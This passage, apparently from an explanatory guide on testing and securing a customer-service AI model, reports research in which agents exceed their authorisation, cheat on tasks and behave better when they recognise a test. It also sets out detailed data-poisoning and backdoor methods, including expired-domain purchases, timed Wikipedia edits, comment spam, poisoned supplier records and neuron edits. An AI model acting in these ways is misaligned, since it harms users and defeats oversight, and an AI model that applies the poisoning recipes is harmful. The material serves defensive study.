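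Answering one disguised off-topic question also made models less likely to refuse later ones. In a two-turn experiment with an HR assistant, each model first received a disguised question that it had previously answered. Llama-3.3's refusal rate then fell from 99.6 to 53.0 per cent for plain off-topic questions and from 68.9 to 2.8 per cent for disguised ones. Tests that start a new conversation for every question would not detect this effect.

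Lei and colleagues tried two remedies that need no retraining, both short instructions added after the user's message. One instructs the model to set the preceding text aside and return to its system prompt. It raised Llama-3.3's refusal of disguised questions from 4.2 to 85.4 per cent, while acceptance of legitimate questions fell only from 99.6 to 98.3 per cent. But acceptance fell from 73.7 to 37.1 per cent with Gemma-3 (27B) and from 96.7 to 56.6 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Mistral's acceptance of legitimate questions in Hindi fell from 66.6 to 18.6 per cent.

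The other remedy tells the model to reduce the question to its simplest form before answering, which removes the disguise. Llama-3.3 then refused 37.1 per cent of disguised questions, a much smaller gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate rose from 37.3 to 70.6 per cent, but its acceptance of legitimate questions fell to 81.9 per cent. Both remedies are easy enough to try, but a deployer has to measure the effect on legitimate requests with its own model and in every language its customers use.

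### Staying within authorisation

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to test what an agent does with its tools, which exam questions don't measure. They turned 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its user's instruction into 286 tasks across ten fields, including finance, travel and healthcare. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (software that runs a model in a loop and connects it to tools), for a total of 6,864 runs. Every task could be finished in an authorised way, but the test environment also left the unauthorised action technically possible. A simulated user answered the agent's questions but never volunteered what the agent was authorised to do.

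Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. The harness also made a difference, with GPT-5.6 Sol exceeding its authorisation in 13.5 per cent of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9 per cent in Anthropic's. A deployer should therefore test the system as it will run, because a published score for the model may come from a different harness. The overall rate was about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 per cent) and high reasoning effort (19.1 per cent).

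Of 6,327 completed runs, 1,209 (19.1 per cent) included an unauthorised step, so completing the task did not show that an agent had behaved well. In one case, a user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and allowed it to consult a forum. The agent posted some of the user's sensitive code there and then reported the correct fix. That run would count as a success if only task completion were measured, and the user, who sees only the answer, might also consider it one.

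Agents acted without authorisation more often under the pressures of ordinary work than under attack. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, the rate was 23.5 per cent under pressures such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut and 17.6 per cent when someone had planted malicious text. A company that tests its assistant only with attacks would miss these failures. Judging runs only by the harm they cause would also miss the 36.6 per cent of unauthorised behaviour that occurred in tasks where it did no direct harm to safety or privacy. Some of that behaviour might not matter to a security team, but in another set of matched pairs, the rates with and without direct harm (17.9 and 20.8 per cent) did not differ significantly.

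Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorisation in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest. Consulting the user might help agents stay within their authorisation, or cautious agents might be both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep.

The 19.2 per cent figure isn't an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The researchers built the tasks around known failures and put some pressure on the agent in each one, which probably raises the rate. But graders looked only for the unauthorised actions listed in each contract, so they could have missed others. The comparisons between configurations, and between completion and authorisation, are more useful to a deployer than the average.

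### Reading more than the task needs

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, apply the strict standard from the recipe example and count every tool call that a request doesn't literally require. Their benchmark has 720 episodes in eight fields that involve private data, with six tools in each field. Annotators decided on the smallest set of tools that would satisfy each request. The main measure is

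number of tools called ÷ number of tools needed.

All seven models made more tool calls than they needed, from 1.18 times as many for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Leaving out necessary calls can make a model's ratio look better, and DeepSeek-v3 was also the worst at calling the tools it needed. The wording of the request made the largest difference. Precise requests produced almost no excess calls, while vague versions of the same requests led to about 2.7 times as many calls as necessary. Customers with a billing problem are often vague, so the accounting company's tests should include messages that only complain about a bill.

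The researchers suggest that models behave as if missing a needed tool were much worse than calling an unneeded one. If c⁻ is the cost of missing a needed tool and c⁺ the cost of an unneeded call, the best policy is to call any tool whose chance of being needed exceeds

c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺).

If missing a needed tool is nine times as bad as calling an unnecessary one, that threshold is 10 per cent, and an agent would call many tools it turns out not to need. The results fit this account, but the researchers present it as an interpretation and haven't shown that models make any such calculation.

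Annotators judged 340 of the extra calls and classed 71.2 per cent as unwanted, 17.0 per cent as neutral and 11.8 per cent as wanted. For precise requests, 93.3 per cent were unwanted, though that figure rests on only 30 calls. For vague requests the share was lower, at 63.9 per cent, because an extra lookup sometimes answered the user's next question. The benchmark is therefore stricter than many users would be, but a company that handles medical or financial records may want it that strict.

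Of the prompts Zhang and colleagues tried in OverAct, the one listing exactly the permitted tools worked best. It lowered the ratio to 0.96, while models still called 95 per cent of the tools they needed. When the list included extra tools, models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. Most deployers don't know in advance exactly which tools each request will need, so they can't expect the same result.

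Asking models to justify each planned call slightly worsened the ratio, from 2.28 to 2.42, on moderately specific and vague requests. Telling them to remove unjustified calls lowered it to 1.74. Doing both lowered it to 1.68, but models called 89 per cent of the needed tools, down from 94 per cent.

### Published cheating rates

Deployers can also consult public rankings. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate at 0.8 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs. Grok 4.7 reached 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon has a rate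 of 8.0 per cent on the tracker, so rates can vary widely between models from the same company.

These differences are large enough to affect the choice of a model, but the rates depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating probability of 11 per cent on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That is the lowest rate on CheatBench but more than twice the model's rate on Gray Swan's tracker.

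Cheating also differs from exceeding authorisation. An agent can fake a result using only the tools it was supposed to use, or do honest work but read an extra mailbox without permission. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of Gray Swan's runs, but no model exceeded its authorisation in more than 23.7 per cent of AuthorizationBench runs overall. A low cheating rate is a reason to shortlist a model for the refund assistant, but the model still has to pass the company's own tests.

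Testers need to observe what a model does as well as ask it about the rules. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of a test or breaks an explicit rule. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but then carried them out, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Claude Mythos Preview also recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

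### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the company runs 300 tests and the assistant passes them all. If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5 per cent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300 this gives 0.99 per cent, and 3/n is a good approximation when n is large. The company can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a model with a higher rate would pass all 300 tests less than one time in twenty. At 10,000 sessions a day, a 1 per cent failure rate means 100 failures. If each were a refund of a full $5,000 invoice, the company would lose $500,000 a day.

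Stronger assurance requires many more tests. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and ruling out one above 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000. A single failure in 300 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

Even the 1 per cent figure is often too optimistic. If only 20 of the 300 conversations include a request for a refund, the company has only 20 tests of refund handling, and the true failure rate there could be as high as 14 per cent. The tests may also not be independent. Suppose the company writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one ten times. If the wording makes no difference, all ten versions of a scenario pass or fail together, so the company effectively has 30 tests and the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5 per cent.

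The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the sessions the company cares about. A clean result on ordinary sessions therefore puts no upper bound on how often a fraudster, or someone who knows a backdoor's trigger, could make the model fail.

### Mistakes by graders

Few companies can pay people to read 3,000 conversations, so another language model usually does the grading. It can do this well when the rule is clear. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a model was highly effective at spotting cheating on programming tasks in unambiguous cases. In AuthorizationBench, the automated grader agreed with a person on 97 of 100 runs. In one of the disagreements, an AI agent that was supposed to send a booking agent the dates of some performances also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The person thought this exceeded the instruction, while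 the grader considered it useful context. The instruction didn't specify whether the extra details were allowed, so a better grader wouldn't have resolved the disagreement.

A small error rate matters more when failures are rare. Imagine that the refund assistant strays in 1 per cent of 10,000 sessions, and that the grader catches 90 per cent of failures but wrongly flags 2 per cent of proper sessions. It flags 90 of the 100 real failures and 198 of the 9,900 proper sessions. More than two-thirds of its 288 flags are false, and the apparent failure rate is 2.88 per cent, nearly three times the true one. If the company has measured both error rates on conversations that people have also graded, it can correct the estimate:

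(flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01.

People who check the flagged sessions will remove the false alarms, but they won't find the ten failures that the grader missed. NIST, the US standards institute, had the same problem when it searched old test records for cheating. People confirmed every case of successful cheating it reported, but NIST warns that its search tool may have missed others. UK AISI treats its own cheating rates as lower bounds for the same reason. A deployer should also have people read a random sample of the unflagged sessions.

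### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. But the company warns that its models' awareness of being evaluated limits how well such results predict their behaviour outside tests.

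An assistant's ability to recognise tests can severely distort the sampling calculation. Suppose an assistant fails in 2 per cent of real sessions but recognises four out of five tests and never fails in those. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.4 per cent, and it has a 30 per cent chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If it also failed in 2 per cent of tests, that chance would be about 0.2 per cent.

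More tests of the same kind won't help if the assistant can recognise them. The company can make its tests harder to recognise by basing them on real tickets, with the names and amounts changed, and running them in a copy of the live system with the usual tools. It should also have people review a random sample of live conversations. If the failure rate there is clearly higher than in testing, the company should rely on the live figure, because either the assistant recognises the tests or the tests don't resemble what customers ask.

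The test tickets must stay out of the next round of fine-tuning, because a model trained on them could learn the answers without getting better at the job. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private for the same reason.

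## Finding who can write to the training data

A clean test result can't rule out a backdoor, so a deployer also needs to know who had the chance to plant one. A stranger can post text on a web page that a crawler may later collect, but editing a company's stored weights requires access to its systems.

### Web pages, encyclopaedias and code

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly releases each cover roughly two billion pages, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). Anyone with a website can write to it, but they can't know which pages a developer will keep. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed two ways around that uncertainty.

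One attack uses expired web domains. Some datasets are only lists of links, mostly to captioned images, and every developer who uses the list downloads the content from those links. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and replace the content. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries. They bought some expired domains and, without serving any poisoned content, logged more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. In an offline test, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025 per cent of a dataset), and the resulting model misclassified the targeted image 60 per cent of the time.

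The other way is to edit Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. The snapshot software worked through the articles in a fixed order from a known starting time, so an attacker could predict, mostly to within half an hour, when it would reach a given article. An edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon reverts it. Without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit records that 6.5 per cent of such edits would get into the English snapshot, and between 0.95 and 25.3 per cent in other languages. Account blocks would hinder large-scale attempts, but an attacker targeting only a few articles could keep trying.

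For datasets distributed as lists of links, the researchers proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and discarding any download that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now include hashes. The check also discards much harmless data, because websites resize and re-encode their images. In one dataset, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched their hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed taking articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and applying moderators' corrections before release. By their figures, extending review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that volunteers catch from 50 to 90 per cent. Neither approach would work for Common Crawl, which has no moderators and no trusted original to compare with.

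Anyone can publish a code repository, so public code is as open as the rest of the web. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes how poisoned code could pass from public repositories into a company's own model during fine-tuning. To test the forensic tool, its developers collected more than a million files from repositories that at least 100 users had starred, or bookmarked. If a model developer applied the same cut-off, an attacker would have to get a change accepted by an established project, take one over or get the stars some other way.

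### From a public comment to a training corpus

An attacker doesn't need a website at all if other people's websites accept comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment reaches a training corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering),

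where each probability is conditional on the steps before it.

They scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release and found comment software on 3.4 per cent. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with short planted ones and ran a standard tool that strips out menus and other clutter. The planted text survived in 71.9 per cent of cases. They then applied the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly documented corpus, and 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed. The result is

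0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 per cent.

Other researchers have used 250 documents to plant backdoors in models of several sizes, so Graf and colleagues use that number as the attacker's target. At a success rate of 0.0013 per attempt, getting 250 documents through takes about 190,000 attempts.

That figure counts attempts on randomly chosen pages, nearly all of which have nowhere to comment. An attacker's software could skip those pages, and by the same figures, the attacker would then need to post only 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300, comments. But in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23 per cent accepted them without an account. An attacker who used only those pages could have software search the roughly 820,000 pages needed to place 6,300 comments, if pages that don't require an account pass the filters as often as the rest.

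The wording of a comment has little effect on whether it survives filtering, because the filters score whole pages. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, not much more than the 5.5 per cent for pages with planted ones, and repeated rewriting by GPT-4.1 didn't significantly improve survival. Since the Dolma 3 filters are public, an attacker could run them first and comment only on pages likely to pass. If every chosen page passed, about 350 comments would be enough. The figure of 190,000 is therefore closer to what a careless attack would need than to the minimum.

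The simulation leaves out several things that would make the attack harder. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues posted only to their own test sites, so their estimate doesn't include moderators, spam filters or other defences against automated posting. They also started with pages that Common Crawl had already collected, whereas a real attacker needs the crawler to return while the comment is still up. AI companies' own crawlers and filters may behave differently.

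Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. In one test, 65.3 per cent of planted claims that one product was better than another survived the rewriting, but only 6.7 per cent of trigger strings did. If a developer rewrote its whole corpus this way, an attacker would need about 15 times as many comments to plant a backdoor with such a trigger, but only about a third of planted propaganda would be lost.

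Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067 per cent. The attack is likely to be smaller than that comparison suggests, because reaching 0.13 per cent would mean commenting on every page that allows it, or about 68 million pages in a crawl of two billion.

Common Crawl doesn't capture advertisements, which would otherwise be an even easier route because anyone can pay to place text on thousands of websites at once. It saves a page's code without running it, and advertisements load only when the code runs. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archive. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose contents the surrounding page can't read. The little text outside the frames came from the advertising software,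 not from advertisers.

### Bought examples, ratings and recorded agent runs

Fewer people can write to post-training data, but each of them has more control over it. Developers buy example conversations and records of agents at work from outside suppliers, and anyone who works for a supplier or poses as one can alter the data. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Malice in Agentland*, using a retail customer-service benchmark that closely resembles the refund assistant's job. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on about 4,000 records of successful work plus some poisoned ones. In each poisoned record, a trigger appeared during an ordinary step and the agent responded by sending the customer's data to an outside server.

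With 40 poisoned records the backdoor never worked, and with 80 it worked in about 1 per cent of tests. With 100, equal to 2.5 per cent of the clean set, it worked in 97 per cent. The poisoned models completed as many ordinary tasks as clean ones, so a company that tracked only completed tasks would not have noticed the backdoor. Because the success rate rose so steeply between 80 and 100 records, a deployer can't treat a weak effect in a small trial as evidence that slightly more poison would be harmless.

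People who rate draft answers have less freedom because they usually choose between answers the model has already written. They can strengthen an existing tendency but can't easily introduce a new one. To influence the ratings, an attacker would have to get hired as a rater by the developer or its contractor, bribe a rater, or steal a rater's login.

Developers increasingly train models on recorded runs of a stronger "teacher" model instead of human demonstrations. An attacker can then poison the data without direct access to it, by controlling something the teacher reads. Boisvert and colleagues simulated a record-keeping tool whose output contained instructions to leak the customer's details. The teacher followed them, and its runs became training examples for a smaller model. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model followed the same planted instructions in 17 per cent of tests. After fine-tuning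 on data that included 200 such runs (5 per cent of the total), it followed them in every test. On web-browsing tasks, the rate rose from 41 to about 92 per cent.

The attack has a practical limit. The planted instructions also served as the trigger, so the attacker has to show them to the finished model too. This is easy for someone who controls a tool or web page that the model keeps using.

### Feedback from users

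A rating button gives every user a small influence on training. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes how attackers could prompt a model to give biased or otherwise undesirable answers and then reward them with a thumbs-up, without entering the developer's systems. It reports no experiment testing this attack. The attack's strength would depend on how many honest users rate answers.

Suppose the refund assistant handles 10,000 sessions a day and customers rate 1 per cent of them, or 100. A fraud ring with 50 accounts that each rated two sessions a day would supply half of all ratings from 1 per cent of the sessions. The ring also needs the assistant to overpay now and then, because it can only reward refunds that the assistant has given.

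### Downloaded models and datasets

Someone who publishes a model controls all its weights. Boisvert and colleagues took models that already had a backdoor and fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples, as an unsuspecting company would. The attack success rate stayed above 90 per cent on the customer-service benchmark and at 100 per cent on the web tasks. The attacker needs only an account on a site that hosts models and a reason for people to choose the upload, such as a familiar name or a good benchmark score.

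In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) report that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can both trigger remote code execution in coding agents, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. Coding agents are especially exposed because running programs is part of their job. The refund assistant has no tool for running programs, so a comparable backdoor could at worst misuse the tools the assistant already has.

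Someone who gets into a company's storage can plant a backdoor in a model without changing the training data. Microsoft researchers planted one by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, with no retraining, using a technique Microsoft calls Lazarus. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) explains that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide the necessary access. A company that builds its own model is therefore exposed too.

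### What attackers have done so far

The poisoning attacks described above are experiments or simulations by researchers. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for expired domains that someone had bought to swap the pictures, and found no malicious case.

The real incidents are cruder. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites files found on public model sites that run malicious code when someone loads them. These are conventional malware in a model's file format. Scanners can look for such code, but they can't recognise a behaviour stored in the weights. In 2016, users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay by talking to it. According to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because it was posting offensive messages. The damage was obvious at once because Tay's users didn't hide it behind a trigger.

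A theft in November 2026 shows how an outsider might get the access that the more serious attacks require. Someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's official Python toolkit for building agents, a package with about 190,000 downloads a month. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the added code copied passwords and access keys, including those for Hugging Face. If a stolen Hugging Face key allowed uploads, the thief could use it to replace a company's dataset or model there. The code's known purpose was to steal credentials, and the report mentions no poisoned data.

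### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to poison language models is by the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to The Decoder, one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which suggests that people may not be the intended audience. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, named the tactic "LLM grooming". In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the group's researchers write only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda.

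The claim became stronger as it spread. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported for the company NewsGuard that ten chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. They wrote that Pravda was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", the pages a chatbot finds by searching while it answers. Meduza (2025) referred instead to training data in its headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*. The difference matters because a deployer can block a website in the search tool, but this does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

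Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 questions based on Kremlin disinformation to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported the false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations came in answers to questions about obscure details that reputable outlets hadn't covered. The researchers attributed these citations to data voids, topics on which a search finds few reliable pages. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

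Their explanation fits the citations well, since a link to a Pravda page usually means that the chatbot found it through a search. It is weaker evidence about training data. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to show up across all kinds of questions, but propaganda in the training data would probably also have the most influence on topics where that data contained little else. Data voids don't rule out intent either, since *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may deliberately target them. The 33 and 5 percent figures come from different mixtures of questions and don't measure the same thing.

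DFRLab, a group at the Atlantic Council that studies influence operations, investigated whether Pravda articles were getting into training data. Common Crawl, an archive from which developers take training data, held 37 articles from the network's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. To find out whether a model had learned such text, the group gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it produced the rest. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test couldn't cover them.

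It did work for one article from the Russian state outlet RT, which Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times and which the model reproduced almost word for word. It failed for another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The RT article supports this only in the sense that a model memorised it. It is unknown whether Pravda's articles have changed what any model treats as true.

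*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network's domains from its training corpus. Blocking domains doesn't remove claims that have been repeated on other sites, such as Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda sites as sources.

### The refund assistant's sources

The accounting company can list its sources in a table by tracing each file back to the people who can change it. The table should include the training software and the assistant's own conversations, which the company adds to the support tickets for the next round of fine-tuning.

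| Source | Who can write to it | What an attacker needs | Closest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web text behind the downloaded model | Anyone who can publish or comment online | A browser, and luck with crawlers and filters | Simulation by Graf and colleagues |
| Downloaded weights | The original developer, whoever uploads a copy, anyone with access to the company's storage | A convincing upload or a stolen login | Experiments by Boisvert and colleagues and by Microsoft |
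| Customers' messages in tickets | Any customer | A subscription | No direct test; a customer writes only half of each example |
| Staff replies in tickets | Support staff | A job, a bribe or a stolen login | No direct test; staff write the other half |
| Ticket files after cleaning | The contractor's staff | A bribe or a stolen login | Experiment by Boisvert and colleagues with bought records |
| The assistant's recorded conversations | Customers, authors of notes and help articles, suppliers of tools | Planted text that the assistant obeys | Experiment by Boisvert and colleagues with a teacher model |
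| Ratings | Support staff and customers | Enough accounts to outvote honest users | Described in *AI Integrity*, without an experiment |
| Training software | The authors of each package, or a thief with their login | A stolen publishing key | Real theft of credentials in November 2026 |

The contractor's files deserve attention first. A backdoor needs training examples that contain both the trigger and the payload, and a customer writes only the message. To create 100 such examples, a customer would have to obtain 100 oversized refunds, which the company's accountants would probably notice. Someone at the contractor could write 100 complete examples in an afternoon without moving any money. The company can at least keep its own copy of the tickets and compare it with the files the contractor returns.

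It has almost no control over the first row. It can't moderate the web or inspect a corpus the original developer hasn't published, so its only real decision there is whose model to download.

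## Estimating how many poisoned documents an attack needs

Until late 2025, researchers usually expressed the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) gave its attacker 0.1 per cent of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens. If an attack needs a fixed percentage of the data, large models look safer than small ones because developers train them on more text. Under a common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, developers use 20 tokens for each parameter (weight) in the model, so an attack on a model ten times as large would need ten times as much poison.

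The experiments couldn't test that assumption because they used the same corpus for every model, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, so 0.1 per cent was always the same amount of text. Testing whether the percentage or the absolute amount matters required an experiment that kept the amount of poisoned text constant and varied the amount of clean data.

### The 72-model experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and corpus size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They ran each setup with three different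 random seeds, which makes 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained some ordinary writing, the trigger and then the payload, a run of random tokens. Researchers can check during pretraining whether the trigger makes the model produce this kind of gibberish. They can't do the same for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a base model with no safety training may comply even without the trigger.

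To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

so a perplexity of 100 means that the tokens had a typical probability of 1 per cent. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger went with visibly worse text.

Models of every size tested acquired a working backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but none did from 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. If an attack had to control 0.1 per cent of the training data, as was previously assumed, it would need 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents. The perplexity figures below are approximate readings from charts published by Anthropic, the AI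 company that makes Claude and a partner in the study.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | 250 documents as a share of the text | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Rise in perplexity with 250 documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 | 400–500 |
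| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 | 400–500 |

The smallest model had the highest percentage of poisoned training data but showed the weakest effect, the opposite of what the percentage assumption predicts. With 500 documents, the effects on models of different sizes were hard to distinguish. In the successful runs, the text generated after the trigger began to deteriorate once the model had seen between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, and halving or doubling the amount of clean text made little difference. The smallest number tried that worked was 250, so the true threshold for this attack is probably lower.

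Average perplexity doesn't measure how many of the 300 continuations turned into gibberish, so the results can't be compared directly with the attack success rates that other studies report.

The older study also has a finding that is closer to this result than its headline figure is. Zhang and colleagues found that a similar gibberish backdoor still had an effect after post-training when only 0.001 per cent of the corpus was poisoned. That is a million tokens, or about 600 documents of the average length in the newer study.

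### Other payloads and fine-tuning

A backdoor that triggers gibberish only has to make the model break down. Souly and colleagues therefore also tested one that makes a model switch from English to German, which requires it to keep writing sensibly. They took Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training and continued training it with poisoned data, varying the share of poison from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Attack success rates were similar for models trained on the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share.

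The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when they included a trigger, and increased the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The results fit the formula

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86ᵏ),

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. To keep the success rate constant while n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, an attacker has to increase k by

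ln(ln 100,000 / ln 1,000) / (−ln 0.86) ≈ 3.4.

By this formula, an attacker needs three or four extra examples when there is a hundred times as much data. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit equally well, so this one isn't reliable outside the range they tested.

They also planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80 per cent success rate, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5 to 9 per cent of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1 per cent of the largest. Boisvert and colleagues needed a number of the same order of magnitude, 100 poisoned customer-service records out of about 4,000.

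The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. In the 1,000-example dataset, an attack needed 20 poisoned examples to succeed 80 per cent of the time, but 90 when the learning rate (which scales each change to the weights) was one-sixteenth as high. Order also mattered in the Llama experiments, where poison worked best when it was spread throughout the data and mostly failed when it all came at the start. An estimate from one training run may therefore be wrong for another run on the same data.

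### Why more clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor

If a fraction ε of the training data is poison, training reduces a weighted average of two losses,

(1 − ε) L_clean + ε L_poison.

Although the formula includes the fraction, more clean data weakens the poison only where clean and poisoned text suggest different continuations of the same passage. If the trigger never appears in clean text, every example of what follows it comes from a poisoned document, however large the corpus. This probably explains much of the result.

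Souly and colleagues suggest a more specific mechanism, in which an attack needs a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned examples. A model processes its data in batches and updates its weights once per batch. Fifty poisoned examples in one batch therefore contribute to a single update, while one in each of fifty batches contributes to fifty updates, each building on the last.

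They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch, using 10, 25 or 50 per cent. The higher the share, the more poisoned examples the backdoor needed, as the hypothesis predicts. When every example in a batch was poisoned, the backdoor took about four batches to reach a high success rate. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is roughly 4,100 poisoned examples.

But the amount of poison in each update presumably matters too, because the number of updates can't explain everything. Four updates were enough in that test, whereas 100 documents scattered through pretraining, over as many as 100 updates, failed to plant the gibberish backdoor, although the payloads and models also differed. An outsider whose pages end up scattered through a huge corpus gets the more efficient arrangement without any effort.

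### Attacks without a trigger

The argument about triggers doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general or change what it says about a product. Clean text covers the same subjects, so it counteracts the poisoned text.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the general loss of quality as the relative increase Δ in a model's perplexity on clean text. In their training runs it roughly followed a power law,

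Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

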